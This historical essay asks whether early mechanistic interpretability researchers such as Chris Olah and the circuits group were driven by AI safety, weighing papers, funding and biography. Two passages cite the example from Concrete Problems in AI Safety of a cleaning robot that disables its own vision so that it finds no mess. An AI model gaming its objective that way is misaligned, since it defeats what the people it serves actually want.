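# Were the early neural network interpretability researchers motivated by AI safety?

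## What would count as being motivated by AI safety?

Interpretability is research into what a trained neural network computes internally and why it gives the outputs it does. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer those computations, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable code. Chris Olah, a Canadian machine learning researcher, started that branch with a small group of colleagues at two AI laboratories, Google Brain and OpenAI, in the second half of the 2010s. Many people now regard it as a kind of AI safety work. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) count a strong "motivation towards AI safety" among the traits that distinguish the branch from the rest of interpretability. People disagree about whether the founders had that motivation when they began, partly because "safety" has at least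 three meanings here and "motivated by" covers several different questions.

### Looking inside a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that nobody chose by hand. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total. In the image networks that Olah's group studied, a neuron passes on zero if the total is negative. Training means showing the network many examples and adjusting the weights after each batch until the last layer gives mostly right answers. One network the group studied takes in the red, green and blue values of every pixel in a photograph and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 labels, such as "labrador retriever".

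*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the pixels and labels at either end of such a network have a clear meaning, but the hidden layers between them, with tens of thousands of neurons, are hard to read. An engineer can print every weight and still have no idea why the network classified the photograph as a labrador.

In computer vision, the usual tool for this problem was the saliency map, a heatmap over the input image that marks the pixels that most affected the answer. For the labrador, the map might light up around the head. That shows where the important pixels are, but not whether the network responded to an ear, to fur or to a patch of lawn that happens to go with dogs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, worked on a different tool, which starts from a chosen neuron and generates an image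 that makes it fire strongly, usually by beginning with noise and gradually adjusting the pixels. If the image fills up with floppy ears, that is good evidence about what the neuron responds to, since everything in the image got there by making the neuron fire more.

A circuit is a small set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave an example that needs no mathematics. In an image network called InceptionV1, some neurons respond to dog heads facing left and others to dog heads facing right. The network keeps the two apart over three layers, in mirrored pathways, and each pathway has negative weights running into the other, so that strong signs of a left-facing head suppress the right-facing reading. Neurons further on then take positive input from both pathways, and they respond to a dog's head whichever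 way it points. A cruder network could have got by with a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The group could also test its reading of the weights: when it took out the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. (Not every neuron has so tidy a reading. Another one in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.)

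The dog circuit itself doesn't show why someone would spend months tracing it. They might want to help a hospital decide whether to trust an image classifier before using it on patients. They might expect machines to become smarter than people and want practice at checking what those machines are doing. Or they might find the structure beautiful, which many scientists would recognise as a reason.

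### The circuits group, effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

"The circuits group" here means Olah and his co-authors on the interpretability articles published between 2017 and 2021 in Distill, an online machine learning journal that Olah co-founded. The group's membership changed over time. Olah arrived at Google Brain as an intern in 2015, moved to OpenAI in 2018 to lead its interpretability team, called Clarity, and left in 2020 to co-found the AI company Anthropic. *Zoom In* has six authors, all then at OpenAI: Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. A group like this doesn't have a single motive. Olah made this point in November 2019, in a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger under the username evhub. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as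 people at all kinds of tasks.) Olah warned that others in the community around Distill would not all share his views, especially on safety. So evidence of Olah's motives doesn't show what motivated Carter or Goh.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members prioritise catastrophic risk from AI because they think that even a modest chance of losing civilisation outweighs most other problems, and that few people work on it. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) connect the field's focus on existential risk particularly to EA and two related movements: rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning, and longtermism, the view that the far future has enormous moral importance. But people can fear an AI catastrophe without any connection to EA, and many effective altruists fund other causes, such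 as fighting malaria.

Open Philanthropy is the largest funder associated with EA. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it chooses causes by their importance, their neglectedness and how much progress money can buy, and that it has helped the couple give over $4 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the EA community among the recipients, alongside global health, animal causes and AI safety. The funder dates its AI safety work to 2015, the year Olah joined Google Brain. Money for AI safety was therefore available through nearly the whole period in question, but its availability doesn't show who wanted it or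 why.

### Three senses of "safety"

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a very broad definition of AI safety that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They contrast it with two narrower uses of the term, one limited to catastrophic risks from future systems and the other to a branch of safety engineering. They consider sharp distinctions between kinds of harm arbitrary for deciding what research to do, and they may well be right. A history of motives still needs those distinctions, because someone worried about a faulty scanner and someone worried about human extinction can describe their concerns in the same words.

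*Engineering safety*, the plainest sense, means making a deployed system reliable enough for uses such as medicine or driving. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave it as a reason for interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They argued that nobody can list every scenario in which a system might fail at a complex task, so testing alone will leave gaps, and explanations are one way to make the effects of those gaps visible. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar defined safety more modestly still, as a model performing within expectations in deployment, and neither definition involves superintelligence.

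*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "AI safety" in the sense of *accident risk*, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that way is quicker, or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. The definition covers harm at any scale, from the broken vase to the actions of a far more powerful system pursuing a badly specified goal, so people could accept it whether or not they take the risk of extinction seriously.

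*Catastrophic risk* means harm on a civilisational scale from advanced AI, including human extinction. People often mean this kind of risk when they describe a laboratory or a forum as working on AI safety, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the phrase has been used this way since it was first used.

Whether a paper counts as motivated by safety depends on which sense of safety is meant. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* opens with three reasons for explaining what neural networks decide: confidence about how the networks will behave in the real world, the detection of bias, and scientific curiosity. The first reason suggests that the article was at least partly motivated by safety in the engineering sense, which is more or less confidence about real-world behaviour. Whether it was motivated by safety in the accident sense is arguable. For the catastrophic sense, the opening is no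 evidence either way. Scientific curiosity isn't a safety motive in any of these senses.

This ambiguity affects a whole literature. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened nearly 2,800 papers and kept 383, dropping any whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. One of their leading examples of work on poor monitoring is a paper that checks whether saliency maps can be trusted, which is both interpretability and safety research but does not concern catastrophe. A great many early interpretability researchers could therefore have cared about safety in this broad sense, but that would not settle the dispute about the circuits group, which concerns catastrophic risk, and accident risk where it borders on catastrophic.

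"Interpretability" was also a loose term. Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that it had no agreed meaning, even though conference papers used it as if it were a technical term. We can therefore infer very little about a researcher's motives from their decision to work on something called interpretability in 2016.

### Four questions inside "why"

Why a researcher began interpretability work, why they continued, how they justified it in public, and why other people funded or joined it are separate questions. Within five years, one person might start tracing circuits because the pictures are beautiful, continue because a friend persuaded them that the work could avert a disaster, tell reviewers it will help with debugging, and take a grant from a foundation worried about extinction. Arguments about the circuits group most often go wrong by using evidence about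 one of these questions to answer another.

The history in Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) separates some of these. They write that the movement started with technical aims in computer vision, and that Olah coined its name to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. Later recruits often came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk that deeper understanding might reduce. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that EA charities have given millions in grants for this research. This is decent evidence about the later recruits and funders, but it has little bearing on what a 2015 intern at Google had in mind.

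The definition from Bereska and Gavves has the same limit, since it describes the field in 2024, after the recruits had arrived. In that November 2019 comment, Olah called Hubinger's account of his thinking a pretty accurate description of his "present views". This bears on why he was continuing the work in 2019, but it doesn't establish why he began it at least four years earlier.

### Four rival accounts

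*Safety came first.* On this account, Olah, or another early researcher, was already worried about catastrophic risk and chose interpretability as a way to reduce it. If so, there should be dated evidence of the worry from before the researcher's first interpretability work, which for Olah means 2015 at the latest. There should also be some sign that the worry led to the choice, such as notes comparing interpretability with other ways of making AI safe. The account predicts little about the published papers, for reasons discussed below.

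*Curiosity came first and safety came later.* If so, the early informal writing should be full of puzzles and pictures, with no mention of safety even where the writer was free to bring it up. Safety should then start to appear at a point a historian can date, perhaps when the researchers changed employers or got a new funder. The research itself shouldn't change much at that point, because the researchers would only have gained a new reason for work they were already doing.

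*Both motives were present throughout.* If so, both should appear from the earliest informal records onwards, and the emphasis should depend on the reader rather than the year, with more wonder in writing for neuroscientists and more risk in writing for a safety forum. This is the most comfortable account to accept and the hardest to refute, because nearly any single document fits it. A long early run of informal, private writing that showed only one of the two motives would count against it.

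*Researchers became concerned about safety and formed ties to EA together, through the same friends.* If so, the record should show both at about the same time and involving the same people, such as co-authors, housemates and people named in acknowledgements. Members of the group without those friends should show less concern. Grants need not predate the first expressions of concern, as they would have to under the cruder explanation that EA money arrived and talk of safety followed.

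Some of these accounts are compatible. The friendship account is about where the worry came from, so it and the claim that safety came first could both be true, provided the friendships are older than the research. It's also quite possible that Olah fits one account and Cammarata another.

### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

The best evidence is a private or low-stakes record from the time, such as a letter, a personal blog post or an offhand forum comment, because the writer had no reviewer to satisfy and didn't know how things would turn out. Writers may still have adjusted what they said to suit their readers, and second-hand accounts may also misstate a person's views. Hubinger warned at the start of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that the post was his interpretation of what Olah believed, so Olah's reply underneath is better evidence than the post.

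Published papers have fixed dates and nobody can quietly revise the reasons in them, but authors write them to persuade a particular field. If a paper gives catastrophic risk as a reason, the idea was around by then, but a paper that doesn't mention it is much weaker evidence about what motivated the work.

Career choices are useful evidence of motivation because they can involve sacrifice. A researcher who gives up a good post to work on a problem probably cares about the problem or about something that comes with working on it, but the choice alone doesn't show which. Olah's move from Google to OpenAI in 2018, for example, is consistent with worry about catastrophic risk and with wanting to lead a team.

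Later recollections rank last as evidence, even though they are the only kind that addresses motive directly. People unintentionally make their pasts sound more coherent than they were, and Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021, so he has a professional stake in the view that safety motivated the early work. A recollection is somewhat more credible when it goes against what the audience wants to hear. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a podcast episode from the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Olah compared these systems to an alien organism that had landed on Earth, and said the question "calling out" for an answer was what goes on inside them. Effective altruists would have welcomed a speech about risk, so the curiosity he expressed there is more believable, though this doesn't make his concern about risk less believable.

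A paper's silence about safety is the hardest evidence to weigh, because safety may still have motivated the work. *Zoom In*, the founding statement of circuits research, came out on 10 March 2020 and does not mention safety. But Olah had endorsed Hubinger's account of his views on AGI safety only four months earlier, and Hubinger recommended *Zoom In* to safety-minded readers as soon as it appeared. So Olah, at least, had safety reasons that don't appear in the article.

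The likely explanation is the readership. Olah and colleagues ended the article by acknowledging some anxiety among interpretability researchers that others didn't take them seriously and thought their work too qualitative to be science. Writers in that position have little to gain from discussing existential risk. Olah and others had also warned in the 2016 paper that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

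If a paper written for a sceptical field doesn't mention catastrophic risk, that is only weak evidence that its author wasn't motivated by it. Suppose, for illustration, that an author who was motivated by it would leave it out of such a paper 80% of the time, and an author who never thought about it would always leave it out. A reader who started at a 50% chance that the author was motivated by risk should then lower it to about 44%. In a field that welcomed the subject, where motivated authors left it out only 10% of the time, the same omission should lower the chance to about 9%. Several papers that leave it out are not much stronger evidence than one if they all appeared in the same journal for the same readers, because the omissions probably have the same explanation.

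Talk of safety on a safety forum or in a grant application is likewise weak evidence of motivation, because readers there expect it and would find its absence odd. Silence about safety is stronger evidence against that motivation where mentioning it would have had no downside. For Olah, that mostly means what he wrote for himself and his friends before he had a field of researchers to impress.

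## Why did researchers outside the circuits group look inside neural networks?

Other researchers had been publishing pictures of what neurons respond to for years before the circuits group's *Feature Visualization* came out in 2017, and they explained why. If most of them gave safety as a reason, it would be odd that Olah wrote so little about it in his early papers. If hardly any did, his not discussing it would be normal, and any safety motive he had would probably have come from outside the field.

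Most of the evidence comes from the introductions to papers, so it shows which reasons researchers expected others in machine learning to welcome and, less directly, what the researchers themselves cared about.

### Computer vision: curiosity and better networks

Feature visualization developed from a method that Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues at the University of Montreal described in 2009. They adjusted an image step by step, changing each pixel in whichever direction would raise a chosen neuron's activation. The later papers that took up the method describe how it works but not what Erhan wanted it for, so it isn't counted here as evidence for or against a safety motive.

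Interest grew after 2012, when a network now called AlexNet won an image recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Nobody could say in any detail why it was so good. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) called this "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint. Their practical complaint was that people who don't understand why a network works can only improve it by trial and error.

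They then showed that understanding a network could help improve it. Their tool ran a network's operations in reverse, from a chosen activation back to the pixels that caused it. When they applied it to AlexNet, they saw that the first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and that the second layer contained artefacts because the first layer sampled the image too sparsely. So they shrank the first-layer filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4. The new network classified images more accurately.

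Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs to find out whether the network was recognising the object or just its surroundings. In a picture of a dog with a ball, the network labelled the image "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but switched to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. An engineer worried about reliability would want this test, but Zeiler and Fergus presented it as a way to answer a natural question about image classifiers, and didn't connect it to any harm.

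A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave a similar reason. These networks had become the standard choice for large-scale image recognition, so it had become more important to know which aspects of visual appearance they had captured. They used Erhan's method to generate a typical image for each label, and they also computed saliency maps. To make a saliency map, they took the derivative of a label's score with respect to each pixel in a photograph. The map marks a pixel as important if its derivative is large, because a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

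In 2013, the advertised use of saliency maps was finding objects in photographs. Simonyan and colleagues entered the method in that year's object localisation contest and got an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on the locations of objects and Simonyan's team hadn't. Researchers later began to treat saliency maps as a way to explain a network's decisions.

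In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues were the most explicit about having two reasons. They wrote that understanding what a network has learned is "interesting in its own right" and also a way to improve models, citing Zeiler and Fergus's redesign of AlexNet. They hoped their software would help newcomers too, since many people were downloading networks without any intuition for why they worked. One of their tools showed every neuron's response to a live webcam. By moving around in front of the camera, they found a group of neurons that responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although "face" wasn't one of the 1,000 labels the network had learned.

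Their other contribution was to make Erhan's pictures easier to recognise. Left to itself, the method tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns that excite the neuron but look like nothing. Yosinski and colleagues therefore tidied up the image after each step, for example by blurring it slightly. (Google Research's *Inceptionism*, the 2015 post that led to the DeepDream images, relied on a similar constraint.)

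Yosinski and colleagues mentioned two findings that could easily have supported an argument about safety, but they used them to discuss visualisation. One of the surprising observations they listed was that the network's answers changed a lot in response to tiny changes in the webcam picture, often just camera noise. To explain why it was hard to generate realistic pictures, they also cited other researchers' recent finding that changes too small for a person to see could make a network misclassify an image.

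In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016; this account follows the 2018 revision) started from the puzzle of why a network's later layers are more useful for deciding what an image shows, even though no layer can add information about the image. To measure how useful each layer is, they attached a "probe" to it, a very simple classifier trained to predict the right label from that layer's output alone, without affecting the network. In a network called ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured.

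Their explanation was that the network rearranges information into a form that is easier to use. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion next to the same kind of data shown as raw computer code. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person escape in time. Their argument mentions no other threat to human life. The practical use they proposed for probes was diagnosing models that train badly.

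Earlier work had found single neurons that seemed to stand for recognisable things, such as table lamps, even though the networks hadn't been explicitly trained to represent them. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to know whether this effect was real, how to measure it and what conditions produced it. They didn't offer better models as a reason for the work.

They gathered images in which people had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the image regions that produced the top 0.5% of its activations. They then divided the area where those regions overlapped a concept by the total area the two covered. If the result was above 0.04, they counted the neuron as a detector for that concept.

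Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons are easier to interpret than mixtures of neurons. Some researchers had found that a random mixture was just as easy to interpret as a single neuron, which would suggest that there is nothing special about a "lamp neuron". Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 neurons and applied a random rotation, replacing each neuron with a mixture of all of them. This loses no information, so a suitably adjusted network could classify images exactly as well as before. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Two networks can therefore perform equally well even though one is much easier to interpret. A safety researcher would find that important, since it implies that building a better network doesn't automatically make it interpretable. For Bau and colleagues, the result settled a scientific question. *Interpreting Deep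 Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the paper, opened with much the same questions.

### Language: what does the network know about grammar?

People who studied networks trained on text could draw on an older tradition. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace it to 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that learned the English past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to model how children learn it, so they examined the network's mistakes during training. They also made a version with only 8 inputs and 8 outputs, small enough to describe completely. A few years later, Jeffrey Elman trained networks to predict the next item in artificial sentences and found that they had grouped words into something like nouns and verbs.

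Some of the work in the 2010s revival was similar. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. These networks, called LSTMs, have memory cells that can carry information forward as they read. Most cells were presumably hard to interpret, but one counted the length of the line, and another stayed on inside quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters. This surprised the researchers because the networks could only learn directly from connections up to 100 characters long during training.

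Karpathy and colleagues gave their reasons in a single sentence, saying that poor understanding of these networks "raises concerns of the lack of interpretability" and makes it harder to design better ones. Those concerns could have included safety, but the researchers didn't specify them, and their experiments don't depend on them.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) studied grammar itself in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A system that just matches the verb to the latest noun will get this wrong, and linguists take such sentences as evidence that people represent the structure of a sentence and not only the order of its words. Linzen and colleagues gave a network the beginnings of more than a million sentences from Wikipedia and had it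 predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural.

It was wrong only 0.83% of the time overall, but most real sentences are easy. With four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, it was wrong 17.6% of the time, which is still far better than guessing. The result depended on training the network for this specific task, though. A network that had only learned to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that this kind of network was a less plausible model of how children acquire language, and added that developers of translation software might want to train for grammar directly. (Most of this study tests behaviour and only part of it looks at the network's internals, but people in the field count it among the founding works.)

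By October 2018 there were enough of these researchers for a workshop, BlackboxNLP. ("NLP" is natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language.) It received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. The organisers explained in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) that neural networks had made language systems more accurate but harder to understand, and that the workshop was for researchers trying to find out what the networks had learned. These researchers took inspiration from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience, and the organisers hoped more neuroscientists would come next time.

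The best paper award went to a study of a grammatical question, how language models keep track of whether a subject is singular or plural. The researchers could tell from a model's internal state whether the subject was singular or plural, and adjusting that state improved the model's predictions. They did this causal intervention inside a language model two years before Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability".

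Alishahi and colleagues were also worried, but about their field's standing. They wanted more rigorous evaluation so that the field could "become accepted as part of mainstream NLP". Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many of these researchers had previously struggled to find an audience. Evidently they shared the worry about being taken seriously that Olah's group admitted to in *Zoom In*.

### Eight introductions, and no clear appeal to safety

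The table below classifies the reasons given in the abstracts and introductions of eight works from 2013 to 2019. "Better models" includes debugging a model or putting it to a new practical use. The last column combines user trust, legal accountability, engineering safety, accident risk and catastrophic risk, because separate columns would have been nearly empty.

| Work | Scientific curiosity | Better models | Trust, law or any kind of safety |
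|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simonyan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for locating objects | No |
| Yosinski and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Karpathy and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Linzen and colleagues | Yes | In passing | No |
| Alain and Bengio | Yes | Yes, mainly for debugging | No |
| Bau and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Alishahi and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

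All eight gave curiosity as a reason and six gave better models. None clearly gave trust, law or safety.

Eight papers are too few to rule out that a fairly large minority of interpretability papers appealed to safety. If 31% did, a random sample of eight would still contain none about 5% of the time. These eight also weren't chosen at random. They are well-known papers by people who wanted to see what networks had learned, so they leave out the many researchers who were designing explanations for doctors, judges or loan applicants. They also leave out an older line of work, from the 1990s, that tried to turn trained networks into readable if-then rules, where the mix of reasons may have been different. The tally is therefore good evidence about the research most similar to the circuits group's, but poor evidence about interpretability as a whole.

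### Where safety did come up

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, is about interpretability as a whole. They noted that Google Scholar listed over 20,000 publications related to the topic from the previous five years, and they tried to work out when people need explanations from machines. They mention safety on the first page and cite three works for it, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Olah had co-written the year before.

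They used "safety" to mean engineering safety, and illustrated it with self-driving cars. In their most specific example, they imagined checking a list of sensor readings that would make a car leave the road by 10 centimetres. They didn't think a system needed explanations just because it was dangerous. They said aircraft collision avoidance systems could do without explanations because people have studied the problem thoroughly and have good reason to trust the results.

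Doshi-Velez and Kim came closest to the accident risks in *Concrete Problems* when they discussed "mismatched objectives", where a system pursues a stand-in for what people really want. For example, a medical program might aim to lower cholesterol and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. The cleaning robot that switches off its vision so that it finds no mess has the same kind of fault. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed mismatched objectives separately from safety, so a reader who searched their paper for "safety" would miss this part.

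The paper appeals to trust, fairness, scientific understanding and a European regulation that the researchers expected to give people a right to an explanation from 2018. Of the categories in this report, it names engineering safety and legal accountability, and it includes accident risk under another name. Catastrophic risk to civilisation isn't among its reasons. It does cite Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers famous for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but as a reference for non-discrimination.

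So people who wrote about interpretability in general were reading at least some AI safety research by early 2017. There was also personal contact. That year a workshop at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, invited Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems*, to speak. The workshop was called "Transparent and interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments". Engineers call a system "safety critical" if its failure could injure or kill people. The invitation shows that the organisers thought Amodei's views were relevant to this audience, but the programme lists his talk without an abstract, so we can't tell from it whether he talked about cars or about superintelligence.

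By the end of 2018, safety had become one of the stock arguments for interpretability. Belinkov and Glass wrote that people who defend interpretability in machine learning usually mention "accountability, trust, fairness, safety, and reliability", and they thought these arguments applied to language systems too. But most individual studies in their own field had other aims. Belinkov and Glass wrote that much of this work tried to find out how networks capture the linguistic concepts that programmers used to build into language systems by hand.

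### Did AI safety unite the two communities?

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) give a very different impression in their recent survey, *Unboxing the Black Box*. They describe how mechanistic interpretability and the interpretability of language systems developed separately, and conclude that the two communities were "united by the same goal: AI safety". If that were right, a safety motive would have been normal in both communities, and Olah's would not have been distinctive.

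The only source they cite for the claim is Saphra and Wiegreffe, who say something different. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that social responsibility, intellectual curiosity and the possibility of improving their tools motivate both communities. They then say that concern about catastrophic risk sets many of the mechanistic researchers apart. They suggest that if people worried about catastrophe lost faith in this research, many of the mechanistic researchers might leave, while others would carry on out of curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use. That prediction wouldn't make much sense if everyone had the same goal.

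"Social responsibility" might count as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's very broad definition, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka do use the word "safety" loosely, at one point pairing it with fostering trust. But even then, safety would be only one of three shared motives, and it is hard to find in the early record. The organisers of BlackboxNLP invited psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists to help them work out what networks learn about language, and didn't give preventing harm as the purpose. The survey's claim is wrong about its source and, as far as the early papers show, about the language researchers too.

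### How unusual was a safety motive?

Whether these researchers were motivated by safety depends a great deal on the kind of safety. The argument that interpretability would make self-driving cars more reliable was familiar in 2017, though less common among researchers who studied individual neurons. It would have been unusual to argue that interpretability might help prevent human extinction, and none of the introductions discussed here gives that as a reason, including the one that cites *Concrete Problems*.

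The early papers are further evidence that Olah's choice of research topic reveals little about his motives. Researchers who gave no safety reason had already generated images from neurons, attached probes to layers and matched neurons to concepts.

Researchers normally gave curiosity and better models as the reasons for their work in papers, whatever private worries those in the table had. If Olah gave the same reasons in his, he may have lacked a safety motive or he may just have been following the custom.

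An early remark by Olah about catastrophe would be stronger evidence. Few of his colleagues in computer vision would have expected or rewarded one, so if he wrote it for them, he probably meant it.

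## What was Chris Olah working on before 2016, and why?

Olah made no such remark in the two long essays, from 2014 and January 2015, that set out his early ideas about understanding neural networks, or in the Google blog posts about DeepDream that he co-wrote later in 2015. AI risk comes up in Open Philanthropy's notes of conversations with him and two friends in spring 2015, but the notes don't record who raised it.

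### From 3D printers to neural networks

Olah left university before finishing his degree, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. He explained why in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. When the G20 summit came to Toronto, police raided the home of an acquaintance of his from HackLab, a community workshop, and mistook the man's hobby chemistry supplies for bomb-making materials. Olah, then a first-year student, went to the bail hearings and later took a year off to attend the whole trial, which ended in an acquittal. (The interviewer dates Olah's departure to 2009, but the summit took place in June 2010.) Olah remembered being frightened and feeling strongly that people should support someone others were abandoning. Looking back, he described what he did as "altruistic, but not especially effective".

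Between hearings he worked on 3D printers. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant for people under 20 to spend two years on a project instead of at university. The Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces 2012 Class of “20 Under 20” Thiel Fellows* (2012) describes his goal as using 3D printing "to reduce the scope of scarcity", by letting anyone with a printer make teaching aids and basic scientific equipment. His project, ImplicitCAD, was software for designing objects. Another 2012 fellow planned to speed up progress in artificial intelligence, so Olah could have chosen to work on AI too.

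Olah seems to have meant the pitch in the press release, since he recalled making much the same one to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell over dinner in 2012 or 2013. The release alone would be weak evidence, because a press release about young people changing the world will make almost any project sound charitable. Karnofsky said the idea didn't seem valuable, though it might be a good way to develop skills. Dario Amodei, a friend of Olah's, was also at the dinner. He was then a graduate student and gave a good part of his stipend to GiveWell. So Olah knew Amodei and had met Karnofsky, who would later run Open Philanthropy, before he published any of his essays on neural networks.

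Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had become excited about machine learning separately, and that Karnofsky had not talked him out of 3D printers and into AI. His denial is a little more credible because an effective altruist interviewer would probably have preferred to hear that Karnofsky had persuaded him.

Michael Nielsen, a writer and scientist in Toronto, brought Olah into the field shortly after AlexNet's success in 2012. Nielsen was working on a textbook about neural networks and ran a seminar to practise for it. Olah's main collaborator on 3D printing had dropped out, and for the next six months or a year Nielsen treated Olah more or less as a graduate student. Olah then began writing to laboratories and giving talks. Yoshua Bengio accepted him as a PhD student, but Olah didn't go. After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, one of its leading engineers, offered him an internship that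 lasted two years.

Olah's internship at Google began slightly earlier than 2015, the date short biographies often give. He was already there when colleagues were working on a 2014 paper about representing Wikipedia articles as lists of numbers, and he drew maps of the results. His first essay about what happens inside neural networks came even earlier, in April 2014. If his concern about safety came before this work, he must have had it by then.

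### What did the early essays say they were for?

Olah opened *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (Olah, 2014) with "concerns" about neural networks. He wrote that it is hard to understand what they are really doing and, when one fails, what went wrong. He then discussed topology rather than any accidents such failures might cause. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies which properties of a shape survive stretching and bending.

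His main example is a disc of points surrounded by a ring of other points, both on a flat page. The network has to distinguish the disc from the ring. Its last step can only draw a straight line, and no straight line separates the two, so the earlier layers first have to move the points into an arrangement that a straight line can separate.

Suppose each of those layers has two neurons. A layer of the kind Olah considered turns a point x into tanh(Wx + b). It multiplies the point's coordinates by a grid of weights W, shifts the result by b, and squashes each coordinate with a smooth function called tanh. If W has a non-zero determinant, each of these steps can be reversed and none of them tears the page. The layer can stretch and bend the picture, but the ring will still surround the disc after any number of such layers. If the determinant is zero, W flattens the page onto a line or a point.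 Some points of the disc then land on points of the ring, and no later layer can separate them.

So two neurons per layer will never be enough, however many layers there are. With a third neuron, the network can lift the disc off the page, and a flat sheet will fit between the disc and the ring. (The two-neuron network that Olah trained still classified 80% of the points correctly, which shows how good a network's score can look when it has no chance of really solving the problem.)

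Olah openly liked some ideas for their beauty. In one experiment, he replaced the last step of networks that recognised handwritten digits with about 1% error. The new step labelled each image according to the most similar known examples, and it cut the error by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. When he trained networks for this method from the start, the error rose to 4% or 5%. He wrote that he had put little effort into tuning them, and added, "I really aesthetically like this approach". A wish to build better models or make AI safer would not explain why he was attached to a method that made the networks several times worse.

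The closest Olah came to a safety concern is in a footnote. A network can get most answers right without properly untangling its data, by stretching the tangled parts very thin, but tiny changes to an input may then change the answer. Olah cited the finding that slight modifications to images could fool some of the best image classifiers, and called it "quite troubling." People now treat such images as a standard safety problem. In the essay itself, though, he objected to the stretching because it looked like a dead end that would hurt performance. He might have been troubled as an engineer, or just because he wanted networks to find the real solution.

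The acknowledgements suggest a connection to AI safety more strongly than the argument does. Olah thanked six people for comments and encouragement, including Bengio, Nielsen, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford. Two years later, Amodei and Steinhardt wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with him. So they were reading his work on neural networks from the start, as the friendship account would predict, but we don't know whether they talked to him about risk or only about topology.

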